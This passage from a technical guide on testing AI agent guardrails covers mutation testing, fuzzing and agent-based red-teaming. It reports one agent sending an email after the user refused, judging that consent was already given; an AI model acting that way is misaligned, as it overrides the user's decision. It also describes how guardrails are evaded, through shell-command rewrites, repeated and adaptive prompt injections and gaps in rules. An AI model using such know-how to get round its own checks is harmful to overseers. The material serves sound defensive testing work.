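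Two models can also agree on a wrong label. People reviewed only development cases before the tests, and one reviewer later checked one model's misses. Having several people check a sample of held-out labels, including some on which the models agreed, would give a better idea of how many are wrong.

Totals can also hide rules that have few test cases. The held-out set has only 16 violations of the rule on writing to a production database. A model that detected all 16 could still miss up to 17% of such violations, and that upper bound would be higher if several of the 16 came from one family.

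### Planting faults

A crude way to check a suite is to switch the guardrail off and rerun the suite. If the results barely change, the suite isn't testing the guardrail. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with individual protections on and off, and measured attack success and useful work separately. Turning on network isolation reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, so those tests clearly exercised it. A read-only mode reduced attack success from 8.3% to 0.8%, but over 90% of those attacks failed even without the mode, so they gave little information about whether the mode worked.

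Mutation testing uses much smaller faults. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (Ennahbaoui and El Hajji, 2013) describes the general method. The tester makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test that gives a different result on a mutant than on the original has detected, or "killed", that mutant. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) credits Martin and Xie with first applying the method to access-control policies, the rules that determine who may do what in a computer system.

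Some changes have no effect. One of Ennahbaoui and El Hajji's examples is a program that finds the smaller of two numbers, x and y. It copies x into a variable called "minval" and then compares y with x. A mutant that compares y with minval behaves identically, because minval and x are equal at that point. Similarly, deleting a rule against force-pushing to the main branch changes nothing if another rule blocks every force-push. No test can detect these equivalent mutants, so they don't count:

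mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If a tester plants 40 faults, 4 have no effect and the suite detects 27, the score is 27/36, or 75%.

The mutation score measures the quality of the tests, not of the guardrail. If a guardrail's only rule forbids deleting backups, a few good tests of that rule could detect every planted fault and score 100%, even though the guardrail would let through every other kind of dangerous action. An excellent guardrail could also have a test suite that detects almost none of the planted faults.

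Nobody can always determine whether a mutant is equivalent. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used a language model to plant privacy faults in the code of Meta's apps. Of the 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests, 25% were trivially identical to the original code. The system judged only 51% to behave differently.

When equivalence is uncertain, the tester can report a range. If a suite detects 27 of 40 mutants and nobody has examined the other 13, the score is between 67.5% (none of the 13 is equivalent) and 100% (all of them are).

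Foster and colleagues also show why a suite needs to do more than run every line of code or trigger every rule. Their system wrote 571 new tests that detected faults the existing tests had missed. If they had kept only tests that ran new lines of code, they would have discarded 277 of the 571.

### Faults in a rule engine

A rule engine applies fixed rules, so the tester can plant faults by editing them one at a time:

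| Planted fault | Likely result | Test that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule against reading login keys | Misses | An action that reads a key |
| Widen "production database" to "any database" | False blocks | A safe write to a test database |
| Change a decision from "block" to "ask" | A prompt instead of a block | A test that checks the exact decision |
| Apply "allow" rules before "deny" rules | Misses | An action that matches one of each |
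| Allow actions that match no rule, instead of asking | Misses | An action that matches no rule |

Tests with dangerous actions detect faults that loosen the policy, and tests with safe look-alikes detect faults that tighten it. A suite without look-alikes could therefore have a good overall score and still detect none of the faults that cause false blocks.

A test suite needs sequences of actions to test rules about sequences. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests a guardrail on 12 single actions and 8 sequences. In one sequence, the agent queries a database and then updates an outside project-management service. Each step is acceptable on its own, but together they can send private records outside. After the rules for sequences were removed, the guardrail still handled all 12 single actions correctly but allowed 4 sequences that it should have blocked, so a suite with only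 the single actions would not have detected the missing rules.

The choice of faults can also make a suite look better than it is. In *TEXT2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written policies into formal access rules and automatically checks those rules for errors. They first planted eight kinds of fault, each designed with a particular check in mind, and the checks detected 915 of 918 mutants. They then planted four more kinds based on errors the system had made. The checks detected at least 96% of three kinds but only 9.2% of the fourth, in which a rule grants access to a whole record instead of one field.

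Habib and colleagues also sorted the faults by their consequences. The checks detected 99.3% of the faults that wrongly denied access and all 438 faults that could grant too much access but left a structurally visible error. They detected only 69 of the 183 faults (37.7%) that granted too much access and still looked plausible. The pooled score for all 1,338 mutants is 91%, which hides the weakness most likely to cause harm. A guardrail tester should likewise report separate scores for faults that cause misses and faults that cause false blocks.

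The most useful result of mutation testing is often the list of undetected mutants. When Habib and colleagues first ran their test, the checks detected none of the invented permissions added to two of the four sets of rules. The checks missed them because they started from the policy's sentences, none of which mentioned those permissions. After the researchers required every permission to have a source sentence, the checks detected all the invented ones.

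A tester can also use a language model to find gaps in a test suite. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a model reads a program and its tests and plants a fault that the tests may miss. A larger set of tests then confirms that the fault is real. Such faults should not count toward the suite's score, because the model chose them for being hard to detect.

### Faults in a prompted classifier

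If the guardrail is a language model with written instructions, the tester can delete or reorder instructions, cut the input short, or substitute an older model. *AgentAssay* lists faults in instructions, inputs and models for agents, and most of them also suit classifiers. Beno's test with shortened inputs was in effect a mutant of this kind, and it was detectable only because the suite included long actions.

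Ravindran and Deochake made a larger change to a guardrail that used a prompted model, removing the explicit rules, the table of risky combinations and the fixed list of reasons from its prompt. On the same 20 scenarios, the model went from no errors to four false blocks and one miss. Because they removed all three at once, this result does not show whether the suite would detect the loss of any one instruction.

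Prompt changes that look harmless can also affect recall. Beno compared prompts that repeated the same introductory text in every rule with prompts that gave it once. One model's recall was 11 points lower with the single introduction, and another's was 7 points higher. Some of the difference may be due to drift in the models, because Beno ran the two versions on different dates. On two other models, recall changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points between identical requests sent two weeks apart. A tester should therefore run the mutant and the original at about the same time.

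Even on the same day, a classifier can give different verdicts on the same action, so one changed verdict doesn't show that a test has detected a fault. *AgentAssay* offers several criteria for a random system. One of them counts a mutant as detected if the pass rate on some test changes by at least a chosen amount and the change is statistically significant. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs needed for each version is:

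n = (1.645 + z)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the pass rates of the original and the mutant, and z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a fault lowers the rate at which the classifier blocks a dangerous action from 95% to 75%, the tester needs about 37 runs of each version. If the rate falls only to 90%, the tester needs about 340 runs of each.

*AgentAssay* treats a mutant as equivalent if a set number of runs shows no significant difference. With too few runs, this rule can inflate the mutation score, because the tester classifies undetected real faults as equivalent and drops them from the denominator.

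Unreliable tests cause the opposite error. Suppose the tester runs each test three times and counts a mutant as detected if at least two results differ from the original's usual result. If chance alone changes each result 10% of the time, one test will wrongly count an unchanged copy as detected about 3% of the time. In a suite of 40 such tests, at least one would do so 68% of the time.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) guards against this by requiring each test to pass twice on the unchanged program before its detections count. But a test that fails 10% of the time still passes twice in a row 81% of the time. A better check is to include some unchanged copies among the mutants and report how many of them the suite wrongly flags.

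Repeated runs are affordable if the tester sends prepared actions straight to the classifier. Running 300 tests 40 times on each of 40 mutants takes 480,000 requests, which would cost about $220 at the price Beno reports for Jev 1.14. *AgentAssay* puts the cost of one complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so the same number of full agent runs would cost at least $2.4 million.

### A study of multi-agent workflows

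*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applied the method to systems in which several agents share a job. In one of its ten workflows, one agent passes airline customers either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats. The workflow forbids the question-answering agent from using the seat-changing tool. A mutant might remove that restriction, send requests to the wrong agent, or make a tool return errors.

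They defined 14 kinds of fault and ran 1,084 mutants, which took 29,601 agent runs. They ran each test three times per mutant and used the majority result. A mutant counted as detected under one of three criteria:

- The structural criterion looks for a change in which tools the agents used, which calls the system blocked, or which agents passed work to each other.
- The outcome criterion looks for a change in the order of steps, or in whether the agent completed or refused the task.
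- The safety criterion requires a successful tool call that the original workflow forbids.

The researchers listed every agent, permitted tool, forbidden tool and handoff in the workflows, and wrote a prompt to exercise each of the 403 items. They then built three smaller suites from these prompts to imitate ordinary testing practice. The table gives the mutation scores, with the number of detectable mutants in the column headings.

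| Suite | Structural (983) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Random tenth of the prompts | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Task-completion tests | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| All 403 prompts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The full suite scored perfectly by definition, because a mutant counted as detectable only if some prompt in that suite detected it. The smaller suites' scores are more informative. The best of these suites detected 99 of the 177 mutants that allowed a forbidden call. Most of its prompts asked agents to do permitted things, so it detected a missing restriction only when an agent happened to try the forbidden tool.

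That makes the score depend on the agent as well as the suite. Kahani and Bagherzadeh used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly small model. They point out that the ordinary suites would score zero by the safety criterion if the agent never tried a forbidden action unprompted. A more careful agent could therefore give the same suite a lower score. Submitting the forbidden action directly tests a guardrail more reliably than waiting for an agent to propose it.

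### The figure for removed restrictions

Kahani and Bagherzadeh report that removed restrictions were the hardest faults for the three ordinary suites, with scores of 0.19 to 0.28. They explain that removing a restriction gives an agent a new capability it seldom uses. The scores don't show that ordinary tests miss about three-quarters of newly opened permissions.

In this system, a mutant that removes the restriction on a tool still doesn't let the agent call it, because the mutant doesn't add permission to use the tool. None of the 126 mutants of this kind allowed a forbidden call. The scores of 0.19 to 0.28 come from the outcome criterion, which counts changes in the agent's steps or final answer. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

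Another kind of mutant did open permissions, by moving a tool from an agent's forbidden list to its permitted list. The ordinary suites detected 49% to 62% of these mutants by the outcome criterion. The safety scores of 0.40 to 0.56 combine these mutants with others that redirected an agent to a forbidden tool. These figures are better evidence about lost protection, but the ordinary tests still missed roughly half of such faults.

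The effect of removing a restriction depends on the system's default. If the system allows everything that no rule forbids, deleting a "deny" rule opens the tool. If it blocks everything that no rule permits, deleting the rule may change nothing, in which case the mutant is equivalent.

When a guardrail has several layers, one layer can hide a fault in another. In Claude Code's auto mode, deleting a user's "deny" rule for a shell command would normally send the command to the classifier, which might block it anyway. A test of the whole system would then show no change, even though the rule was missing. Testing the rules without the classifier, as well as testing the whole system, would reveal the fault.

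### Rules nobody wrote

Every mutant is an altered copy of the existing policy. If the policy has no rule against, say, publishing an unfinished software package, the mutants won't have one either. The original and the mutants all allow the action, so a test of that action can't tell them apart. A suite can therefore get a perfect mutation score without testing for the missing rule.

Tests written from the policy have the same weakness, because they copy its omissions and mistakes. Mutation testing can even remove evidence of a gap, because it treats the original program as correct. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* discards individual tests that fail on the unchanged program. Discarding them makes sense when the test is wrong, but if a test covers publishing an unfinished package and the guardrail allows it, the failed test has found a real miss. A guardrail tester should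 check failed tests by hand and keep the valid ones as known misses, even though they cannot contribute to the mutation score.

New scenarios can reveal missing rules only if they go beyond the existing ones. Beno's 16 later scenario families tested the same rules as the original suite, which covered 28 of the product's 67 rule templates. They could only show whether those rules worked in new situations.

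Ideas for missing rules have to come from outside the policy. Good sources include incident reports, other products' rules, audits of allowed actions, and people who know the agent's tools but haven't read the policy. Ravindran and Deochake recommend using independently written scenarios alongside mutation tests, and say their own checks do not show that their policy is complete.

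## Fuzzing a guardrail

Fuzzing looks for errors in a guardrail by automatically generating test cases, often thousands of them. These can include cases that people writing a test suite didn't think of, and a fuzzer can use the results of earlier cases to choose later ones. Mutation testing instead changes the guardrail to find weak tests.

### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer repeats five steps:

1. Pick a seed, which is an ordinary starting case such as a request to tidy a folder. Seeds can come from a test suite, from logs, or from incidents such as the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected.
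2. Vary the seed, for example by rewording the request or changing a file name or an amount.
3. Run the new case in a sandbox with a fresh copy of the same files, so that earlier runs can't affect the result.
4. Check whether the guardrail made an error.
5. If the case came closer to an error than most earlier cases did, keep it as a new seed. Use the kind of variation that produced it more often.

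The fifth step turns a random search into a guided one. Most variations don't cause an error, so a fuzzer that learned only from errors would get little feedback.

A tester can vary either the user's request or the action the guardrail checks. Varying the request tests the agent and the guardrail together, but every case needs a full agent run. Sending actions straight to the guardrail is much faster, although some of the errors this finds will involve actions that no agent would propose.

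### Why the oracle is the hard part

A fuzzer for ordinary software can look for crashes, but a guardrail usually keeps running normally after it allows a dangerous action. The fuzzer therefore needs another way to recognize the error, and labeling thousands of cases by hand is impractical.

A language model can judge the cases, but it makes errors too. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a guardrail based on formally verified rules, includes an audit of 88 customer-service episodes that a judge model had flagged. In some of them, the judge had failed to account for reliable evidence. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming that the guardrail had allowed because the test environment reported that the line was abroad.

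A guided fuzzer makes this problem worse because it favors cases that the judge flags, whether or not the flags are correct. If the judge has a systematic weakness, the search will tend to find it and produce many more examples of it.

### Checking effects on files and the network

One oracle checks the effects of an action and needs no judge model. Before each run, the tester adds marked files that the task gives no reason to touch, such as a fake login key, and directs all network traffic to a fake server. After the run, a program compares the files with their earlier state and checks logs of file reads and network traffic. The guardrail has missed a dangerous action if it allowed one that deleted a marked file or sent out the fake key.

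The tester also writes the requests so that none of them permits access to the marked files, and therefore doesn't have to judge in each case whether access was authorized.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) used file effects in a sandbox to check 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that at least 69% did not fully block the operations they targeted.

This oracle detects only the effects that the tester prepared for. For example, it misses a misleading email that an agent sends to a legitimate recipient, because no marked file changes and no secret reaches the fake server.

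### Same effect, same verdict

Another oracle compares the guardrail's verdicts on two actions that have the same effect, given the same user request and context. If the guardrail blocks one and allows the other, one verdict is wrong, so this test can expose both false blocks and misses.

Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents by treating two task descriptions as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same final state. A related method, differential testing, sends the same input to several systems that should agree. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) uses it to test software that allows or denies agents' tool calls.

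*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) ran a same-effect test on eleven guards. Benchmarks usually present an action as a structured call, with a tool name and a list of arguments, but coding agents often write the same action as a line of code or a shell command. The study used a program to rewrite each benchmark action in these forms, then converted each rewrite back to confirm that the tool and arguments had not changed. It also made trivial changes, such as adding a space at the end, to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

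The table shows results for seven guards on 868 safe actions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The first five are specialized agent guards, and the last two are general-purpose models.

| Guard | False-block rate for structured calls | Change when written as shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
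| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points |

TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of the 868 safe actions. It also caught 6.6 percentage points more of the dangerous ones, but it got worse overall at telling the two apart. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge plans or whole sessions and did poorly even on the structured calls, so their results are weaker evidence about guards that check single actions. TS-Guard and StepGuard do check single actions, but only TS-Guard changed much. The study included too few guards to explain the difference.

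Removing the agent's explanation also leaves the action unchanged, but it raised AgentDoG's false-block rate by 11.9 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 3.2 points. In Claude's case, the agent's explanation often repeated the injected instruction, which made a safe action look suspicious.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger could remove the effect of the code and shell forms by converting each action back to a structured call before passing it to the guard. This works for their rewrites because each one is reversible, but not for arbitrary code that an agent writes.

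A guard can pass a same-effect test and still be inaccurate, because the test can't detect an error that the guard makes on both versions of an action. Qwen 3.8 27B's verdicts barely changed between versions, yet it blocked 35% of the safe AgentDojo actions.

Different verdicts can also be deliberate. *LEANGUARD* stops any call whose effect its rules cannot determine. It stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands. Stopping a harmless, authorized command is still a false block, but the developers may accept such errors.

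### SEFZ

*No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEFZ, a fuzzer for agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, such as managing documents or controlling a smart home. Many skills include safety rules, such as requiring the agent to get the user's confirmation before deleting anything. SEFZ looks for ordinary requests that lead the agent to break these rules.

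SEFZ records each run as a trace, which is a graph of the agent's tool calls, the files and services it used, and its requests for confirmation. Links show which events led to others. Labels show what an event does, such as handling user input, changing something, or asking for confirmation.

SEFZ turns each safety rule into a forbidden path through this graph, which runs from a start to an end without passing through a required gate. For the deletion rule, the start is the user's input, the end is a deletion, and the gate is a confirmation. If the trace contains such a path, the agent broke the rule. A language model extracts the parts of the rule from the skill's text, and ordinary code builds the path from them. SEFZ also adds some general forbidden paths, such as exposing a password without confirmation, in case the skill has no rule against them.

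The paths also show how close a run came to a violation. A run scores 1/3 if it contains the start of a path, 2/3 if it also contains the end, and 1 if the two are connected without a gate. An agent that asks for confirmation and then deletes the file therefore scores 2/3. SEFZ combines the run's highest score with its novelty, the share of event patterns in the run that no earlier run contained:

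reward = 0.7 × highest path score + 0.3 × novelty

For a run with a path score of 2/3 and a novelty of 0.5, the reward is about 0.62.

SEFZ varies a user's message in 16 ways, grouped into four families: rewording the action, making consent less clear, giving a reason to skip a required step, and choosing destinations and values near a stated limit. The instructions for generating variations forbid prompt injections and jailbreaks, and another model rejects any variation that looks hostile.

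A bandit algorithm decides which family to use next. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. SEFZ chooses among the four families and a fifth group aimed at the general paths, using a method called Thompson sampling:

1. Give each group two numbers, a and b, that both start at 1.
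2. For each group, draw a random value from a beta distribution with those numbers. The average of this distribution is a/(a + b).
3. Use the group with the highest value.
4. When the run earns a reward r, add r to that group's a and 1 − r to its b.

Groups that earn high rewards come up more often. Groups with few trials still get a turn because their random values vary widely.

Li and colleagues ran each varied case three times and merged the traces, because an agent can behave differently each time. They stopped testing a skill after 50 cases, or earlier if 15 cases in a row produced no new violation or if SEFZ had found a violation of every rule.

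### What SEFZ found

SEFZ found violations in 120 of 402 real skills (29.9%). It averaged about 11 minutes per skill, and 78% of the violations appeared within 15 minutes.

In one case, an agent using a skill for office software showed the user a summary of an email and asked for confirmation. The user refused, but the agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already agreed by providing the details. The skill required a "yes" but did not define what counted as one or specify what the agent should do after a refusal.

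Reading the rules would not have revealed many of these problems. In 46 of the 120 skills, a separate language model had rated every safety rule as well written.

The 29.9% is the share of selected skills for which the search found at least one violation. It doesn't measure how many skills overall break their rules, because Li and colleagues started with 13,433 skills from one marketplace and kept only those that had explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive resources and came with working code. It also doesn't measure how often requests lead to a violation. Merging three traces makes detection even more likely, and could in principle create a path that no single run followed.

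To find out which parts of SEFZ mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran each version on the same 50 skills:

| Version | Skills with a violation | Cases until the first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full SEFZ | 17 | 5 |
| No feedback from earlier variations when writing new ones | 12 | 6.5 |
| Random choices instead of the bandit | 11 | 9 |
| Fixed rewording templates instead of model-written variations | 8 | 14 |

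Model-written variations made the largest difference. The evidence that feedback helped is weaker. The full version found 17 skills, and the version without feedback found 12. Even if the 17 included all 12, all five differences would favor the same version by chance about 6% of the time.

SEFZ's oracle still relies partly on a judge model. Ordinary code searches for forbidden paths, but a language model labels the events in the trace, and a wrong label can produce a wrong result. Broad labels also cause errors. Posting a comment and registering an outside address for notifications may get the same label, so a rule against one can flag the other. Li and colleagues say they saw very few such cases. They reported previously unknown violations in 26 skills, and maintainers or the marketplace had confirmed three of them when the paper was submitted.

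SEFZ tested whether an agent followed rules in a skill's instructions when users made benign requests. It did not test attacks or a separate classifier, such as the one in auto mode, which might have stopped some of the violations.

A tester could adapt the method by adding a guardrail to the sandbox and counting a violation as a miss only if the guardrail let the harmful action run. Some guardrails would also give the fuzzer a more detailed score. The decision models Beno tested return a probability for each rule, so an action just above the blocking threshold would count as a near miss.

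### What it means to find nothing

A guardrail may still have errors even if a fuzzer tries 10,000 inputs and finds none. How often new inputs still trigger new behavior is one sign of how much remains undiscovered.

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) proposes measuring what fuzzing can establish by treating it as a problem of estimating unseen species. An ecologist whose survey keeps turning up new insect species has probably missed many others. In fuzzing, a "species" is a kind of program behavior. For a guardrail, it could be a combination of the tool used, the rules triggered and the verdict.

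The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show a new behavior is:

chance of a new behavior ≈ behaviors seen exactly once / inputs tried

If 12 behaviors appeared exactly once in 10,000 inputs, the estimated chance that the next input will show a new behavior is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, which is about one in 830.

To see why the formula works, suppose a behavior has probability p on each input. The chance that it appears exactly once in n inputs is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as p(1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the behavior is absent from the n inputs and appears in the next one. Adding up over all behaviors gives the formula, which doesn't require the tester to know how many behaviors exist or how common they are.

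Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while working on German naval codes. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* illustrates it with 2,000 simulated messages, each with a three-letter key. Of these keys, 802 appeared exactly once, giving an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

If the fuzzer has found no errors, any error would be a new behavior, so an error can't be more likely than a new behavior. In the example, the Good-Turing figure of 0.12% is therefore an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals an error. For 10,000 independent inputs without an error, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit of 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it shows how often the fuzzer is still finding new behavior.

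The estimate depends on what the tester counts as a behavior. If every different command text counts, almost every input is new and the estimate is close to 100%. If only the verdict counts, the estimate quickly falls to zero, so it is a poor measure of what the fuzzer has covered.

The estimate is also too high when one input shows several new behaviors. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th run of a program reaches a long, previously unvisited section of code. The standard formula gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's method instead counts the inputs that contain at least one behavior seen only once, which gives 3/100, or 3%. If the 12 rare behaviors in the guardrail example came from only five inputs, this method would give 0.05% instead of 0.12%. In tests on eight real programs without feedback, its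 median error was about a fifth of the standard formula's.

Neither version covers errors that the oracle can't recognize or inputs that the fuzzer can't generate. Böhme's example is an app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find that failure. Similarly, a fuzzer that sends a guardrail only single actions can't test how it handles harmful sequences of actions.

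### How feedback biases the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. A guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to make later inputs more likely to reach something new. An estimate based on the whole search can understate the next input's chance of reaching something new, because it includes early inputs that had little chance of doing so.

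*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators made for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might stop too early, because reaching the intended level of risk would take a search orders of magnitude longer. Earlier results in *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) had suggested that the difference between guided and unguided fuzzing might not matter much, since the estimates became more accurate as a guided fuzzer ran for longer.

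Corrections for this bias are still rough. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on guided fuzzing of eight programs. One used only the inputs generated since the fuzzer last added a seed, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low for every program. The most accurate made a separate estimate for each seed and combined them according to how often the fuzzer used each seed. Its estimates were about 33 times too high, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

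A simpler solution is to separate the search from the estimate. After a guided search, the tester can fix the set of seeds and the probability of each kind of variation, then generate another 10,000 inputs without feedback. The Good-Turing estimate is valid for inputs generated this way, but not for users or attackers who produce different ones.

### Why the share that gets through is not a miss rate

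A guardrail might allow 30% of a fuzzer's inputs. That figure can't serve as a miss rate, partly because some of those inputs are probably safe. Even among the dangerous inputs, the share that gets through depends on how the fuzzer searched.

Suppose a fuzzer sends 10,000 dangerous actions to a guardrail and finds its first gap at the 1,000th. It then favors variations of that action, and 3,000 of the 10,000 get through, a rate of 30%. If it had stopped at the first success, the rate would have been 0.1% for the same guardrail with the same gap.

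A report is more informative if it groups the successful inputs by cause and gives the number of distinct gaps, along with the seeds, the number of inputs and the oracle. The tester can then search logs of ordinary work for actions that fit each gap. If none of a million actions chosen at random from the logs fits a gap, the rule of three puts that gap's frequency in that work below about three in a million.

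A gap this rare in ordinary work still matters if attackers can find it. An attacker can plan several steps toward a goal, while a fuzzer such as SEFZ only varies cases and keeps the promising ones.

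## Red-teaming with AI agents

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find out how it fails. An AI agent can do much of this work. It writes an attack, reads the result and plans the next attempt, so it imitates a determined attacker more closely than a fuzzer does. How often it succeeds depends heavily on how many attempts it gets and what it learns from each one.

### Attack success within k attempts

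Suppose an attacker has 1,000 different attacks and a guardrail stops all but two of them, for an average miss rate of 0.2%. An attacker who tries them in random order will need about 334 attempts, on average, to find one that works. After that, the attacker can repeat it every time, so about 97% of the first 10,000 attempts will succeed.

A more useful measure starts from a list of goals, such as sending a secret file to an outside address, and gives the attacker k attempts at each:

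attack success within k attempts = goals reached at least once in k attempts / all goals tried

If attempts are independent and each attempt at goal i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected share of goals reached within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the goals. This share depends on how a guardrail's failures are spread across goals. Suppose two guardrails each let through 1% of single attempts. The first fails 1% of the time on every goal, while the second always fails on one goal in 100 and never on the rest. Within 100 attempts per goal, attackers reach 63% of the goals against the first guardrail and 1% against the second.

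The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some attacks evidently had a much lower chance than others, so nobody could have calculated the 63% from the 4.7% alone.

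The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that no attack on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt success rate to 57.1%.

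A tester who has run each attack n times can estimate success for any smaller number of attempts. If c of the n runs succeeded, the chance that a random k of them include at least one success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 2 successes in 10 runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The tester then averages the estimates over all the attacks. This method works only for repetitions of a fixed attack. An adaptive attacker's fifth attempt depends on the first four, so the tester has to run the whole sequence from the beginning, preferably several times.

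### Feedback, access and cost

Attackers can often rehearse on their own copy of a product. Auto mode stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row, but that limit protects one user's session and does little against someone who practices elsewhere. A report should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had, and also:

- what the attacker learned from each attempt, such as whether it succeeded or why the guardrail blocked it
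- what the attacker knew about the guardrail, and whether they had its instructions or its model weights
- what the attempts cost in money, computing and human work

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive attacker that doesn't know which defense it faces and sees only how often each attack works. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attacks, suggests why some did better, and writes a new one. It does this for six rounds per goal. Each round takes several agent runs, because the new attack is scored on several user tasks that read the same outside content.

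Ma and colleagues compared this attacker with a fixed attack that comes with a standard benchmark. These are the success rates for four defenses protecting an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model:

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter screen the text that an agent reads. DRIFT limits the agent's tool calls, so it is closer to an action guardrail. It withstood attacks better, but it lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut that rate by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

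The adaptive attacker did best when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Against PIGuard, it succeeded in 54.2% of those cases, compared with 17.3% when the user's request specified everything. Testing only with precise requests would therefore make such a filter look safer than it is.

Even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on what attackers could do. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier attack methods the same number of agent runs as AutoDojo. Against DataFilter, the best earlier method succeeded 5.7% of the time and AutoDojo 33.4%. A tester who had only the earlier methods could have concluded that DataFilter was robust to adaptive attacks. In a few cases AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack, because its rules required it to produce something new. A real attacker would use whichever worked better,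 so a tester should report the higher figure.

Attackers with more information can do much better. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told the attacker how each defense worked and let it read the defense's responses for up to ten rounds. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also get a list of page elements. The extra information can't explain the whole gap between this result and AutoDojo's, because the agents, attacks and defenses also differ. Still, readers couldn't interpret either figure if it were labeled only "adaptive attack".

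The same defense can also get very different scores on different tests. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tracks the risk an agent accumulates during a task. With this defense, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time on a benchmark whose attacks come from an autonomous red-teaming agent, down from 38.7% without a defense, and at most 1.4% of the time on three other benchmarks. Some of that difference may come from the tasks and from the agent's model, which was GPT-5.4 on the first benchmark and GPT-4.1 on the others.

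### Retrying and adapting

Extra attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from them. To measure how much adaptation adds, a tester has to compare an adaptive attacker with one that makes the same number of attempts but ignores the results.

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) is a benchmark of 215 scenarios in which an agent uses business services such as email and customer records, and an attacker has planted text in something the agent will read. A language model writes new attack text for each run. If the attack fails, the model gets feedback from a judge model and tries again, up to five times.

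Across 96 cases, retrying raised the attacker's success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Adapting to the feedback added another 8.3 points (95% interval −4 to +21), which is consistent with either a large benefit from adaptation or none. Dingeto and Leeney also note that when an attack kept failing for a basic reason, such as the agent refusing to use any tool that changes data, the attacker mostly reworded what it had already tried.

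Successful attacks took 1.67 attempts on average, and 64.8% of them worked on the first attempt. Both figures leave out attacks that failed all five attempts, so they can look alarming even for a system that stops most attacks. A curve showing the share of all scenarios broken after each of the five attempts would include those failures.

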